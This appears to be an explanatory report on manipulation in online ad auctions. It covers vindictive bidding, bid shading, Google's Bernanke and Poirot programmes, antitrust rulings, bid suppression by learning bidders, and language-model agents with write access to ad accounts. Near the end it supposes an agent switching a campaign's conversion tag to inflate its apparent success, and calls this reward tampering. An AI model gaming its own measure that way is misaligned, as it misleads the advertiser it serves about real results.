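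Ann can retaliate by bidding 98 cents. She drops to second place and pays 10 cents a click, while Ben has to pay 98 cents for clicks worth 50 cents to him. Ben then bids just below Ann, and the two keep undercutting each other until she bids 56 cents and he bids 55. Ann is then back in first place and would gain nothing by moving down again.

With $100 to spend, Ann could originally buy 200 clicks. If she never reacts to Ben's 99-cent bid, she gets 101. If she keeps responding until the bids settle, she pays 55 cents per click and gets about 182. The tactic therefore does far more damage to an advertiser that isn't paying attention, or to one whose software never changes its bid.

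There is some evidence that advertisers used vindictive bidding. The company GoToast sold bidding software with a rule named Gap Jammer, which Zhou and Lukose identify as vindictive bidding. They also collected the top seven bids on 55 keywords related to "inkjet", where competition was strong, and found that about 40% of neighbouring bids were tied or a cent apart.

The gaps between bids are weaker evidence than the product. A single snapshot of the bids can't show whether Ben moved up to a cent below Ann to raise her costs or Ann moved to a cent above Ben to get the higher position. Some advertisers may also have kept the habit of outbidding rivals by a penny from Overture's first-price auctions.

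Gap Jammer is a clear case of software acting on a rival, which is one sign of resource grabbing. But a programmer wrote the rule and an advertiser chose to use it, so the case is evidence about their motives. Gap Jammer also depended on information that bidders now rarely have. Zhou and Lukose got their data from a public Overture tool that displayed everyone's bids. A bidder on a modern exchange would have to guess how high it could bid without accidentally winning.

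### Bid shading after 2019

When Google's exchange moved to first-price auctions in 2019, honest bidding became expensive. Advertisers responded with bid shading, which means bidding less than an impression is worth. The software estimates the chance of winning at each possible bid and picks the one with the best expected result. For a profit maximiser that values an impression at 10 cents, the calculation might look like this:

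| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 50% | 4 cents | 2.0 cents |
| 7 cents | 70% | 3 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 8 cents | 80% | 2 cents | 1.6 cents |
| 10 cents | 95% | 0 cents | 0 cents |

It should bid 7 cents. The chances in the second column come from past auctions, so a bidder new to the format will often get them wrong.

Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) measured this adjustment in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*. Publishers switched to first-price auctions at different times, so the study could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. Immediately after a switch, the price of a sold impression rose by 35% to 75%. In the later switches, the increase faded as bidders learned to shade their bids.

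Simple auction theory predicts something like this. Under certain assumptions, first-price and second-price auctions earn the same revenue on average once everyone has adjusted, so publishers' early gains came mostly from bidders that had not yet done so.

Bid shading lowers what publishers receive, but calling it manipulation would make the term too broad to be useful, because a first-price auction gives every bidder a reason to shade and the exchange knows this when it chooses the format. The term better suits conduct that changes how the auction works for others, or that succeeds because they have been misled about the rules. Gap Jammer is a borderline case because it openly exploited a published rule, but its only use was to hurt a rival.

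Bid-shading software learns from data how far to bid below what an ad slot is worth to the advertiser. Economists had worked out the strategy itself decades before engineers built systems to carry it out.

### Project Bernanke

A bidder that also runs the auction has more ways to influence it. Google owned an exchange, AdX, a publisher ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and two buying tools. Google Ads, formerly AdWords, mostly served smaller advertisers, and DV360 served large ones.

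Much of what is known about Google's secret auction programmes comes from two antitrust complaints, one filed by Texas and other states in 2020 and the other by the Justice Department in 2023. Both quote internal Google documents, but the complaints are allegations, and the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote.

According to the states, Google introduced Project Bernanke in 2013. Google Ads normally sent AdX its two highest bids for an impression. Under Bernanke, Google Ads sometimes withheld the second bid, which lowered the price the publisher received. It still charged the winning advertiser the higher price and pooled the difference. It used this money to raise other bids, so that its advertisers won auctions they would otherwise have lost.

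Suppose Ann and Ben use Google Ads and Cal uses a rival buying tool. In the first auction, Ann bids 10 cents, Ben 8 and Cal 5. In the second, Ann bids 6 cents and Cal 9. The table ignores Google's fees.

| | Ordinary second-price auction | With Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| First auction: winner | Ann | Ann |
| First auction: Ann pays | 8 cents | 8 cents |
| First auction: publisher receives | 8 cents | 5 cents |
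| Added to the pool | 0 cents | 3 cents |
| Second auction: winner | Cal | Ann |
| Second auction: winner pays | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Taken from the pool | 0 cents | 3 cents |
| Second auction: publisher receives | 6 cents | 9 cents |

In the second auction, Google Ads raises Ann's bid above Cal's 9 cents, charges her only 6 cents and takes the other 3 from the pool. Cal loses an impression he valued more than Ann did. Google Ads wins twice instead of once, without spending any of Google's own money.

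The publishers receive 14 cents in total either way, so a publisher that owned both impressions would lose nothing in this example. If two publishers owned them, one would lose 3 cents and the other would gain 3. The states say that the original programme balanced the pool separately for each publisher, while a later version, Global Bernanke, let money move between publishers.

The states cite an internal estimate that Bernanke would bring in $230 million in 2013. Google acknowledged in court filings that the programme existed and that it had not told publishers how it worked. It denied wrongdoing, arguing that buying tools routinely use past bids to improve new ones and that its rivals had comparable data. It also argued that such programmes helped its advertisers win more impressions and benefited publishers overall. The example shows that publishers' total revenue might not fall, but that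 Cal could lose business to a tool bidding with money from another auction.

Of these cases, Bernanke's pool comes closest to a bidder gathering money so that it can win more later. The pool held money that the first publisher would otherwise have received, and Google Ads used that money to beat rival buying tools. Google's engineers designed the pool, the withheld bids and the subsidies, while software calculated the size of each adjustment from past auctions. The pool would be strong evidence of learned resource grabbing if a learning system had discovered the scheme through its reward.

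### Project Poirot

Poirot began in DV360 in 2017. At the time, some exchanges that called their auctions second-price charged winners more than the second-highest bid. Poirot used auction results to identify exchanges where lower bids gave advertisers better value, and lowered DV360's bids there.

Suppose an advertiser values an impression at 10 cents and the next-highest bid is 5 cents. One exchange runs a real second-price auction. Another claims to, but charges 90% of the winning bid.

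| Advertiser's bid | Price on the honest exchange | Price on the other exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 5 cents | 9 cents |
| 6 cents | 5 cents | 5.4 cents |

Lowering the bid from 10 to 6 cents saves nothing on the exchange that runs a true second-price auction, and it would lose the auction whenever a rival bid between those amounts. On the exchange that only claims to run one, the lower bid saves 3.6 cents. A bidder can therefore detect a false second-price auction by testing whether its own bid changes the price it pays.

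Google defended Poirot by saying it saved advertisers money on exchanges that had misdescribed their auction rules. The Justice Department alleged that Poirot also shifted spending from rival exchanges to AdX, and that Google wanted to weaken header bidding. Header bidding lets a publisher collect offers from several exchanges before Google's ad server selects an ad, which gave those exchanges a better chance against AdX.

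Both accounts could be true, because a bid reduction that saves an advertiser money also takes revenue from the exchange. It also matters a lot whether Google applied the same test to its own exchange, AdX, which was then running programmes that could make a winner's price depend on its own bids.

Poirot had a larger learned component than Bernanke because its discount for each exchange came from data. Its engineers still decided what it would detect and how it would respond. Apart from its possible effect on competition, Poirot was bid shading aimed at exchanges with misleading rules.

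### Fees and floors that moved with the bids

Dynamic revenue share changed AdX's fee from one auction to the next. AdX normally kept about 20% of what the buyer paid. If a rival exchange had offered the publisher 8 cents and AdX's best buyer bid 9, AdX could pay the publisher only 7.2 cents after its usual fee, and the rival would win. With dynamic revenue share, AdX could cut its fee to 1 cent, pass on 8 cents and win the impression.

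The first version only lowered AdX's fees. A second version, introduced in 2016, also raised them in other auctions to recover the money. Suppose AdX keeps only 1 cent of a 9-cent payment in one auction. In another, a buyer bids 15 cents for an impression that has a rival offer of 8 cents. With the standard 20% fee, the buyer would pay 10 cents and the publisher would get 8. AdX could instead charge 11 cents and keep 3. Across both auctions, buyers would pay 20 cents and AdX would keep 4, so its average fee would still be 20%.

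The second buyer pays a cent more than it would have paid in an ordinary second-price auction. It could have avoided this by bidding just over 10 cents, so bidding its full value was no longer its best strategy. The programme helped AdX win impressions that it would have lost at its usual fee. Google defended the programme as a way to sell more impressions and said that it kept the average fee the same. Critics objected that AdX could use what it knew about rival offers to cut its fee only when the cut would win the impression.

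Beginning in 2015, AdX's reserve price optimisation used past bids to set minimum prices, or floors, for individual buyers. If Ann regularly bids 10 cents and the next-highest bid is usually 4, a floor of 8 cents doubles what she pays. The publisher can also lose a sale to her. If she values an impression at only 7 cents one day, it goes to the 4-cent bidder instead.

The states alleged that Google kept the programme secret at first while telling buyers that honest bidding was their best strategy, even though honest bids now raised their future prices. Google announced the programme in 2016. It argued that the programme increased publishers' revenue and that floors are a normal part of second-price auctions.

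A learning bidder could in principle lower its own floor by bidding less. Suppose Ann's floor is always 80% of her average bid in the previous week. If her software cut its bids from 10 cents to 6, it would lose every auction in the first week, giving up a profit of 2 cents per impression. Her floor would then drop to 4.8 cents, and she could win again at that price, making 5.2 cents per impression as long as she kept bidding 6.

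That would be a real case of a bidder giving something up to change a rule. Software trained over several weeks against floors that respond to bids could learn to do it. But the states' complaint describes an exchange learning from its bidders, and it doesn't describe any bidder learning to manipulate the exchange. Google's engineers designed both AdX programmes, and the software set the fees and floors.

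### The liability ruling on display ads

Judge Leonie Brinkema's April 2025 decision in the Justice Department's case centred on other conduct. She found that Google had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP, so publishers who wanted full access to Google's advertisers also had to use its ad server. She rejected the claim about a third market, for the ad networks that advertisers use, because the government had not proved that this market existed.

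Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, names three auction policies that strengthened the monopoly:

- First Look gave AdX the chance to buy an impression before other exchanges could make live bids.
- Last Look let AdX see the best offer from header bidding and beat it by a cent.
- Unified Pricing Rules, introduced in 2019, stopped publishers from setting higher floors for Google than for other buyers.

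Last Look helped dynamic revenue share by giving AdX the rival's 8-cent offer in the example above. Without that number, AdX would have had to guess how far to cut its fee. Google's managers set all three policies as rules for the auction, and none of them required a bidder to discover anything.

### The price of a search ad

In a separate case in Washington over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had a monopoly in general search text ads and had used it to charge more than a competitive market would allow. His opinion describes several adjustments to the auction, which it calls pricing "knobs".

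One of them, known as squashing, made the runner-up more competitive. In simplified form, Google ranks ads by multiplying each bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose Ann bids $4 with a 10% chance of a click, and Ben bids $3 with a 5% chance. Their scores are 40 and 15 cents. Ann pays the lowest price that keeps her ahead:

Ann's price = Ben's score / Ann's chance of a click = $0.15 / 0.10 = $1.50

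If Google treats Ben's chance as 6%, his score rises to 18 cents and Ann's price rises to $1.80. Ann keeps the top position and neither bid changes, but $900 now buys her 500 clicks instead of 600.

Another adjustment sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when their scores were close. Ann could make a swap less likely by bidding more. If another advertiser ranked above her, her higher bid could also raise that advertiser's price.

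Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's advertising products, testified that Google had sometimes raised prices by about 5% and tended not to tell advertisers about such changes. Judge Mehta found that Google tried to keep its increases small enough for advertisers to mistake them for "noise", the normal ups and downs of an auction. Google argued that prices reflected improvements in its ads, but Mehta was not persuaded that better ads explained the increases.

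Google's adjustments manipulated the auction in the sense that they changed how it worked for people who didn't know about them. People at Google chose each adjustment and tested its effect on revenue, just as they later chose to make the company's bidder aim for advertisers' cost targets. An advertiser's autobidder would have detected only that clicks cost more.

### Remedies and appeals

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code for DFP's final auction decision and, if those steps did not restore competition, sell the rest of DFP. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Brinkema rejected all three proposals in a two-page order on 2 September 2026 and accepted most of the proposed rules on Google's conduct. She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke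 antitrust law*.

Her full opinion was unsealed later that month. Montoya, who thinks the remedies change very little, reports that Brinkema considered a sale too complex and criticised the government for not having a buyer lined up. The judge also weighed the possibility that AI would disrupt advertising on the open web. Under her ruling:

- Publishers can reach Google Ads demand without using AdX, and advertisers can reach publishers that use DFP without going through AdX.
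- DFP has to work with other exchanges as it does with AdX, and share live auction data with them.
- Google Ads can't steer bids to Google's own exchange and ad server unless doing so serves the return goals its advertisers have set.
- A monitor and a technical committee will oversee Google for six years. Montoya says that the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen, though Rijo describes their proposal as ten years of restrictions.

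The Department of Justice (2026) described this as "substantial relief". The rules do limit the bid routing that a scheme to favour AdX would depend on. But the judge refused almost all of the proposed protections against retaliation and left DV360, where Poirot ran, out of the data-sharing and interoperability orders.

Publishing DFP's auction code might have helped outsiders detect unfair treatment of rival exchanges. According to Rijo, a software expert estimated at trial that this would take 24 months. The public would still have seen only the ad server's final decision, not the changes Bernanke and Poirot made to bids earlier, inside Google's buying tools.

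In September 2025, Mehta's remedy in the search case dealt with secrecy more directly by ordering Google to disclose material changes to its search ad auctions, though he declined to make it sell Chrome. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed the following month.

In the display ad case, Brinkema gave the two sides 30 days from her September order to propose a final judgment, and appeals normally have to wait until a judge enters one. Google said in 2025 that it would appeal the part of the case it had lost. The Justice Department has not ruled out appealing the refusal to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

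## Do bidding algorithms learn to keep prices low together?

If two advertisers both bid low, both save money, but either can then win every auction by bidding slightly more than the other. Human bidders sometimes prevent this by illegally agreeing to keep bids low. In some simulations, learning algorithms arrive at low bids without any agreement, and researchers at Alibaba saw the same thing while developing a bidder for a live platform. Economists often call this algorithmic collusion. Bid suppression is a safer term because it means only that bids and revenue are below the competitive level, whatever the cause.

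### Two learners that settle on low bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders that valued every impression at $1 and could bid from 5 to 95 cents, in steps of 5 cents. Both used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the long-run worth of each possible bid. After bidding *b*, the software updates its estimate for that bid:

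new *Q*(*b*) = (1 − *η*) × old *Q*(*b*) + *η* × (profit + *γ* × highest *Q*)

The step size *η* was 0.05 and the discount factor *γ* was 0.99. The software usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. It keeps no record of past auctions beyond these estimates, so it can't learn to punish a rival that outbids it.

After as many as a million auctions, bidders in second-price auctions had settled on 95 cents, the highest bid allowed. In first-price auctions, the average revenue was only 24 cents. Theory doesn't predict this gap. In a single auction, both formats should lead to bids of 95 cents. When the same bidders meet repeatedly, low bids can be stable in either format, and taking turns winning is easier to sustain in second-price auctions.

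Banchio and Skrzypacz think the low bids come from a cycle, which might run like this in a first-price auction:

1. Ann's and Ben's software both bid 30 cents. Each wins half the time and averages 35 cents of profit per auction.
2. Ann's software happens to try 35 cents. It wins every time and makes 65 cents per auction, so it switches.
3. Ben's software now loses every auction. Its estimate for 30 cents falls until it tries other bids and eventually matches Ann's.
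4. Each wins half the time again, but the average profit is now 32.5 cents. Ann's software has not updated its estimate for 30 cents since it stopped bidding that amount, so the old bid starts to look better.
5. Both bidders drift down, and if they reach 30 cents at about the same time, they stay there until one of them tries something higher.

In a second-price auction, Ann would pay Ben's bid whether she bid 35 or 95 cents, so her software gains nothing by bidding just above him. Ben then has to bid much higher to match her, and nothing pushes the two bids back down.

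Further simulations gave less support to other explanations. Bidding stayed competitive when the price was mostly the losing bid plus a small share of the winning bid, even though no single bid is always best under that rule. That makes the simplicity of second-price auctions, where one bid is best whatever the rival does, a weaker explanation. Results were about the same when bidders could experiment only with neighbouring bids. When both bidders started at 40 cents and experimented enough, bids climbed back to the top in second-price auctions but stayed low in first-price ones.

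The bids stayed above 5 cents because a bidder experimenting at random hardly ever wins with 5 cents, so it rarely discovers how profitable that bid would be if both made it. Bids also stayed low when the bidders experimented constantly over 100 million auctions, though the bidders kept moving between several low bids. Adding a third bidder made suppression harder, but suppression returned when Banchio and Skrzypacz raised *γ* to 0.999.

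### Telling bidders the winning bid

In the basic simulation, a losing bidder is told only that it lost. Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran a version that told bidders the highest rival bid, so the software could calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. Bids in first-price auctions then rose to around 90 cents. Once Ben matches Ann at 35 cents, her software can calculate that 30 cents would have lost, so it lowers its estimate for that bid, which removes the reason to return to it.

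When Google moved its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, it began telling buyers the minimum bid they had needed to win. Banchio and Skrzypacz see this as support for their explanation, but the support is weak because the same information helps an ordinary bid-shading system work out how low it can bid. They also warn that more sophisticated software could use the information to monitor rivals and take turns winning with them.

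*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) found mixed results for this remedy in a broader set of simulations. It ran Q-learning bidders 1,024 times while varying ten features of the software and the market. Showing bidders the previous winning bid raised average revenue by about 4%. But revenue was about 9% lower when bidders updated every estimate at once than when they updated only the estimate for the bid they had made. The drop was smaller in first-price auctions, but it was still the opposite of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found.

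### How much depends on the learning algorithm?

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids and then changed the settings. Originally, every estimate starts at $100, more than any bid could earn, so the software tries every bid before it settles. When the estimates started at zero and the software kept experimenting, the bidders learned to compete. Cutting *γ* from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids closer to the competitive level.

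Bidders with a higher *γ*, which gives the future more weight, end up with lower bids. This is probably because of the way old estimates linger, not because the software plans to keep future prices low. The update adds the same future term, *γ* × highest *Q*, whichever bid the software has just made, so if the estimates were accurate, that term could not make one bid look better than another.

Bichler and colleagues also paired Q-learning with other algorithms. Against Exp3, which tries each bid with a probability based on that bid's past rewards, the Q-learner reached the competitive level, though slowly. Most other pairings did too, except when some Q-learners were paired with either of two simple algorithms. This is more reassuring for the open web, where rival advertisers may use different companies' software, than for a search engine or social network, where one company's bidder may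 act for nearly everyone in the auction.

Low bids can also come from the objective. Many buying platforms compete on return on investment, meaning profit divided by cost, and Bichler and colleagues modelled bidders that maximise the average return per auction. In the earlier bid-shading example, where an impression was worth 10 cents, a profit maximiser's best bid was 7 cents. A return maximiser would bid 6 cents, because it multiplies the chance of winning by profit divided by cost:

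- at 6 cents, 0.5 × 4/6 = 0.33
- at 7 cents, 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.30

Their model has two bidders, values spread evenly between zero and $1, and a minimum price of 5 cents. A bidder with the highest possible value bids about 50 cents if it maximises profit and about 25 cents if it maximises return. The lower bid is close to the average in the Q-learning experiment, but here each bidder is making its best response to the other, so it would gain nothing by bidding more.

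Prices can also stay low in second-price auctions. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) notes that profit-maximising learners don't learn to bid their full value in them, which lowers revenue. This happened in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, where one bidder valued the impression more than the other. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders had equal values, so the loser could always gain by bidding more.

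### Alibaba trains its bidders together

Alibaba's platform bids for millions of advertisers, so its researchers could train competing bidders together. *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) begins with a simulation of two agents with separate budgets. Each agent can see its remaining budget, the time left and the value of the impression to its advertiser. The winner pays the second-highest bid.

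The researchers trained competing agents by rewarding each for the value it won, and cooperating agents by rewarding both for the total value the pair won. They repeated the experiment with different total budgets and different ways of dividing the money.

When the agents competed, the one with 70% of the money won between 36 and 41 units of value, depending on the total budget, while its rival won between 16 and 21. The richer agent often took impressions worth more to the other. Cooperating agents mostly gave each impression to whichever of them valued it more. With the largest reported budget, they won 64 units of value in total under each of three budget splits, compared with 57, 56 and 58 for competing agents.

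But the cooperating agents also learned to bid very low. The platform's revenue under the three splits was 28, 26 and 30, compared with 69, 85 and 71 when the agents competed.

Suppose an impression is worth 10 points to Ann and 7 to Ben, and each of their bidding agents receives the total points as its reward. If Ann's agent bids 2 cents and Ben's bids 1, Ann wins and each agent earns 10 points. If Ben's agent outbids Ann's, each earns only 7. If Ben's agent instead raises its bid to 1.9 cents, each still earns 10, but Ann has less money for later impressions. Because the reward is shared, the losing agent has no reason to push up the price.

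Wen and colleagues describe this as collusion and say the agents bid low to save budget. This is one of the better examples of learned instrumental behaviour in a bidder, because no one programmed the low bids and the agents were rewarded for impressions, not savings. Each agent stayed within its budget, so this is not resource grabbing. The researchers had also given the agents a common goal, so the agents didn't have to overcome a conflict of interest to cooperate.

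Saving may be only part of the explanation. When money is plentiful, the shared reward barely depends on price, so low bids could persist because training gives the agents no incentive to raise them. Retraining the agents with unlimited budgets would help separate the two explanations, since the agents would then gain nothing by saving.

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2021), another team working with Alibaba, warned of the same problem in *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search*. Earlier cooperative systems, they wrote, allowed every advertiser in an auction to bid an extremely low price. Advertisers who set their own bids provided some competition, but more and more of them were switching to the automated service. The team addressed this by requiring the platform's revenue to stay above a share of the total sales value.

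### Adding agents that set minimum bids

Wen and colleagues tried to keep the better matching without the low prices. First they divided the total reward according to the agents' bids:

agent *i*'s share = exp(*bᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*bⱼ*/*T*)

The temperature setting, *T*, controls how much a higher bid increases an agent's share of the reward. If Ann bids 2, Ben bids 1 and *T* is 1, Ann's agent gets 73% and Ben's gets 27%. If *T* is 4, the shares are 56% and 44%. A very high *T* produces nearly equal shares, as under full cooperation, while a *T* close to zero gives almost everything to the highest bidder.

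They then paired each bidding agent with a "bar agent", which learned to set a minimum bid for it. When the bid reached the minimum, the bidding agent received its share of the reward and the bar agent received a reward equal to the price paid. Otherwise both got nothing. The bar agent therefore gained by raising the minimum as high as the bidding agent would still meet. Wen and colleagues used the bar agents only in training, so the live auction rules didn't change.

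To make training practical, Wen and colleagues grouped advertisers by whether they wanted clicks, purchases or items added to baskets, and trained one policy for each group. In one test on past auctions, revenue was 99.6 with no minimum, 114.3 with a low fixed minimum and 134.6 with minimums set by bar agents. A high fixed minimum raised revenue to 164.9 but reduced the total value advertisers won.

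The table shows results from a separate test using a six-hour log of Alibaba's search auctions. The mixed system is the one with divided rewards and bar agents.

| Training method | Revenue, equal budgets | Total value, equal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets | Total value, unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 86.8 | 104.1 | 85.0 | 99.6 |
| Cooperating | 66.9 | 104.3 | 52.9 | 103.0 |
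| Mixed | 80.6 | 105.3 | 69.0 | 103.4 |

With equal budgets, cooperation cut revenue by almost a quarter and barely changed the total value. Cooperation helped more when budgets were unequal, presumably because it could restrain a richer group.

Wen and colleagues ran the mixed system on 1% of Taobao's display ad traffic for five days, from 30 January to 3 February 2021. Compared with competing agents, it raised total value by 4.6% and lowered revenue by 3.9%. They did not test fully cooperating agents live, so the evidence that full cooperation causes a large fall in revenue comes only from simulations and past data. The smaller fall in the live test might reflect some remaining bid suppression, or just a different set of winners and runners-up. The published results give no margin of error.

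### Bidders with budgets

Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders had no budgets, whereas most deployed autobidders have to make a budget last. Rawat compared several kinds of bidding software and found that the effect of the auction format depends on which kind the bidders use.

| Bidding software | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 0.8% higher (could be chance) |
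| Q-learning, changing values | 11.0% lower |
| LinUCB, a contextual bandit | 19.0% lower |
| Thompson sampling, a contextual bandit | 8.7% lower |
| Pacing with a shadow price | 9.0% higher |
| Pacing with a feedback controller | 28.7% higher |

A contextual bandit learns which bid earns the most in a given situation, such as when an impression is worth a lot to the bidder, but it does not plan for later auctions. LinUCB favours bids whose payoffs are still uncertain, and Thompson sampling picks each bid with a probability that matches its chance of being the best.

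The first row doesn't directly contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz, because it averages over many settings, including four bidders instead of two and software that ignores the future. The software may not account for all of the reversal in the last two rows, because the pacing runs drew advertisers' values from a different distribution than the bandit runs. The pacing bidders also lowered their bids only to save budget and never looked for the lowest winning bid. With plenty of money in a first-price auction, they would pay far more than they needed to. Real buyers shade their bids, so the 28.7% advantage is probably too high for a live exchange.

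Competition and budgets usually affected revenue more than the auction format did. With LinUCB, going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 57% of the average. With shadow-price pacing, quadrupling budgets raised it by 94% of the average.

Rawat warns that pacing can look like collusion in the data. Suppose Ann and Ben each value every impression at 10 cents but can spend an average of only 3 cents per auction. If they split the impressions equally in a first-price auction, each can afford to bid 6 cents. An investigator would see two rivals making the same low bid day after day. But if each budget rose to 4 cents per auction, the bids would rise to 8 cents, and a cartel would be unlikely to raise its bids for that reason.

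### How to find the cause of low bids

Bichler and colleagues describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learners setting shop prices learned to keep them high, punish a rival's price cut with a period of low prices, and then gradually return to high prices. These algorithms could base their prices on past prices. According to Rawat, the same group later distinguished this from spurious collusion, where the software hasn't explored enough to find that undercutting would be profitable. Rawat also cites findings that pacing systems can cycle or get stuck in one of two states, even in simple markets.

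An experimenter could help to tell these causes apart by raising one bidder's bids for a while and watching its rivals.

| Cause of low bids | Likely response from rivals | What should raise bids |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | Bid high for a time, then return to low bids | Removing the software's record of rivals' past behaviour |
| Poor exploration | Change only as losses alter their estimates | More experimentation |
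| Unstable controllers | Keep swinging, as they did before | Smaller corrections |
| Ordinary saving | Bid more until their spending is back on schedule | Larger budgets |

Punishment and ordinary saving could look alike in this test. If Ann's bids go up, Ben wins fewer auctions and falls behind on spending, so his pacing controller raises his bids. The experimenter would need his budget records to see that he isn't retaliating. Changing budgets at random would be a good second test, because it should strongly affect bidders that are saving.

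The investigator would also need losing bids, each bidder's code, predicted values and targets, and a record of what the software learned after every auction. Public auction data rarely include any of this. Bichler and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell even whether bids are below the competitive level without knowing what impressions are worth to bidders.

### One agency for several advertisers

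Rivals can keep prices low without learning to cooperate if the same agency bids for them. If Ann, Ben and Cal value an impression at 10, 7 and 4 cents, Ann normally pays 7 cents in a second-price auction. If Ann and Ben use the same agency and it withholds Ben's bid, she pays 4. Google's Project Bernanke worked in a similar way but pooled the saving instead of giving it to the winner.

*On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this strategy for autobidders with a return target. In each auction, only the group member with the highest value competes. Value maximisers have more to gain from this than profit maximisers because they often bid above an impression's value. If Ann and Ben each bid one and a half times their value, Ann pays 10.5 cents for an impression worth 10. With Ben out of the auction she pays 4, and the saving lets her meet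 her target while bidding more for other impressions.

The paper proves that, for a common class of learning algorithms, the group wins at least as much value this way in the long run as its members would by bidding separately. Members' returns also improve on average if the savings from not competing with each other outweigh any loss from a member bidding far above its value and beating an outside bid that no one in the group should have matched.

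In one simulation with two members, coordination raised the total value they won from 0.643 to 0.666 per auction. Their payments fell by about a third, from 0.654 to 0.446, so most of the benefit came from lower prices. Gains were larger in a simulation based on prices from iPinYou, a Chinese buying platform, where four members raised their total from 0.620 to 0.928. But those data don't identify bidders or show whether any coordinated. Guan and colleagues drew the members' values at random from past winning prices.

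Here a central planner chooses who bids, and the learning algorithms only adjust how much. If the members are rival companies, this looks much more like a conventional cartel than two Q-learners whose bids drift towards 30 cents. American and European competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement or concerted practice. Rawat reports that no jurisdiction has penalised collusion that independent algorithms learned by themselves, but that enforcers already target shared pricing software, as in the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents.

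An agency paid to get good returns has a reason to keep prices down. A platform that bids for advertisers and also sells the ad space usually has the opposite incentive, which helps explain why both Alibaba teams worked to prevent low bids.

### Evidence from real ad auctions

The best evidence of coordination in real ad auctions concerns people and agencies. Guan and colleagues say researchers have observed coordinated bidding in online advertising, citing a 2023 study of search auctions by Decarolis and colleagues. An earlier paper from the same group examined how marketing agencies that bid for several clients could affect auction revenue.

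No study described here identifies a deployed ad bidder that learned by itself to keep prices low together with its rivals. Bichler and colleagues write that some exchanges reported losing revenue after they switched to first-price auctions, and Goke and colleagues found that prices drifted back down. Bidders that learned to keep prices low together could explain both results, but so could ordinary bid shading or bidders that maximise return on investment. Exchanges also switched at different times, which may have moved advertisers' spending from one exchange to another.

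Stronger field evidence comes from shops and petrol stations, where the concern is high prices instead of low bids. Rawat cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins rose by 9% to 28% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Even these data can't show which features of the software or the market caused the increase.

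## Do language-model agents that buy ads behave differently?

During 2026, several large platforms began letting general-purpose AI agents make changes in live ad accounts. These agents are language models, like those behind Claude and ChatGPT, connected to software tools they can use without step-by-step instructions. An advertiser might ask one why sales fell last week and tell it to fix the problem. The agent can then read the reports, pause one campaign and start another.

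A language-model agent that buys ads mostly takes over the campaign manager's job. Running a language model for every impression would usually be too slow and expensive, so an autobidder still sets each bid. The agent chooses the autobidder's budget, target and goal, which a bidding formula cannot change.

### Write access to live accounts

Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent find and use another company's tools. According to PPC Land, Meta first let Claude and ChatGPT create and edit campaigns on 29 April 2026. In July it opened the same connector to any developer with a Meta app, as *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) describes. One early user, the software company Triple Whale, has connected what it calls an "autonomous AI operator" for online shops.

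Meta's *Ad creation and management* lists tools that let an agent create a campaign, set its budget, audience and optimisation goal, edit an existing campaign, and switch on a paused one. Amazon Ads offers a tool that builds a complete campaign from a single prompt. MediaPost's *Amazon Ads MCP Server Moves To Open Beta* reports that agents can also adjust account settings and view billing data.

An early version of the connector for AI agents from X, formerly Twitter, had 23 tools. In August, *The week AI agents got the ad account* (Rijo, 2026) counted ten that could make changes to a live, funded account. The connector now has 74 tools, which agents can use to create the tracking tags that record conversions and to choose which tag a campaign uses.

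An agent that controls the conversion tag can change how its own success is measured. Suppose a shop spends $1,500 on ads that bring in 100 sales, or $15 a sale, and tells an agent to cut the cost per conversion to $10. A bidding formula would have to lower its bids. The agent could instead switch the campaign's tag from purchases to newsletter sign-ups, which would be reward tampering. If the same money then brought in 300 sign-ups, the reported cost per conversion would fall to $5, though the shop might be making fewer sales.

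The same kind of access could also help an advertiser correct a bad measure. According to Meta's *Ads MCP Server*, agents can set up conversion lift studies, which are experiments that estimate how many sales the ads caused. An agent told to increase that number could use a study to check whether it was paying to reach people who would have bought anyway.

### Permissions and spending limits

The platforms' documents describe different levels of control. Meta and X separate permission to read an account from permission to manage it. Amazon Ads' *User permissions definitions for the Ads API* distinguishes viewing campaigns from editing them. Google's official connector is still read-only.

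| Platform | What an agent can change | How the advertiser can restrict it | Safeguard before a new campaign starts spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Campaigns, budgets, audiences and goals | Read-only access, or rules that block certain changes or require approval | The campaign starts paused, and the AI client asks for confirmation |
| X | Campaigns, budgets, audiences and conversion tags | Read-only access | The campaign starts paused |
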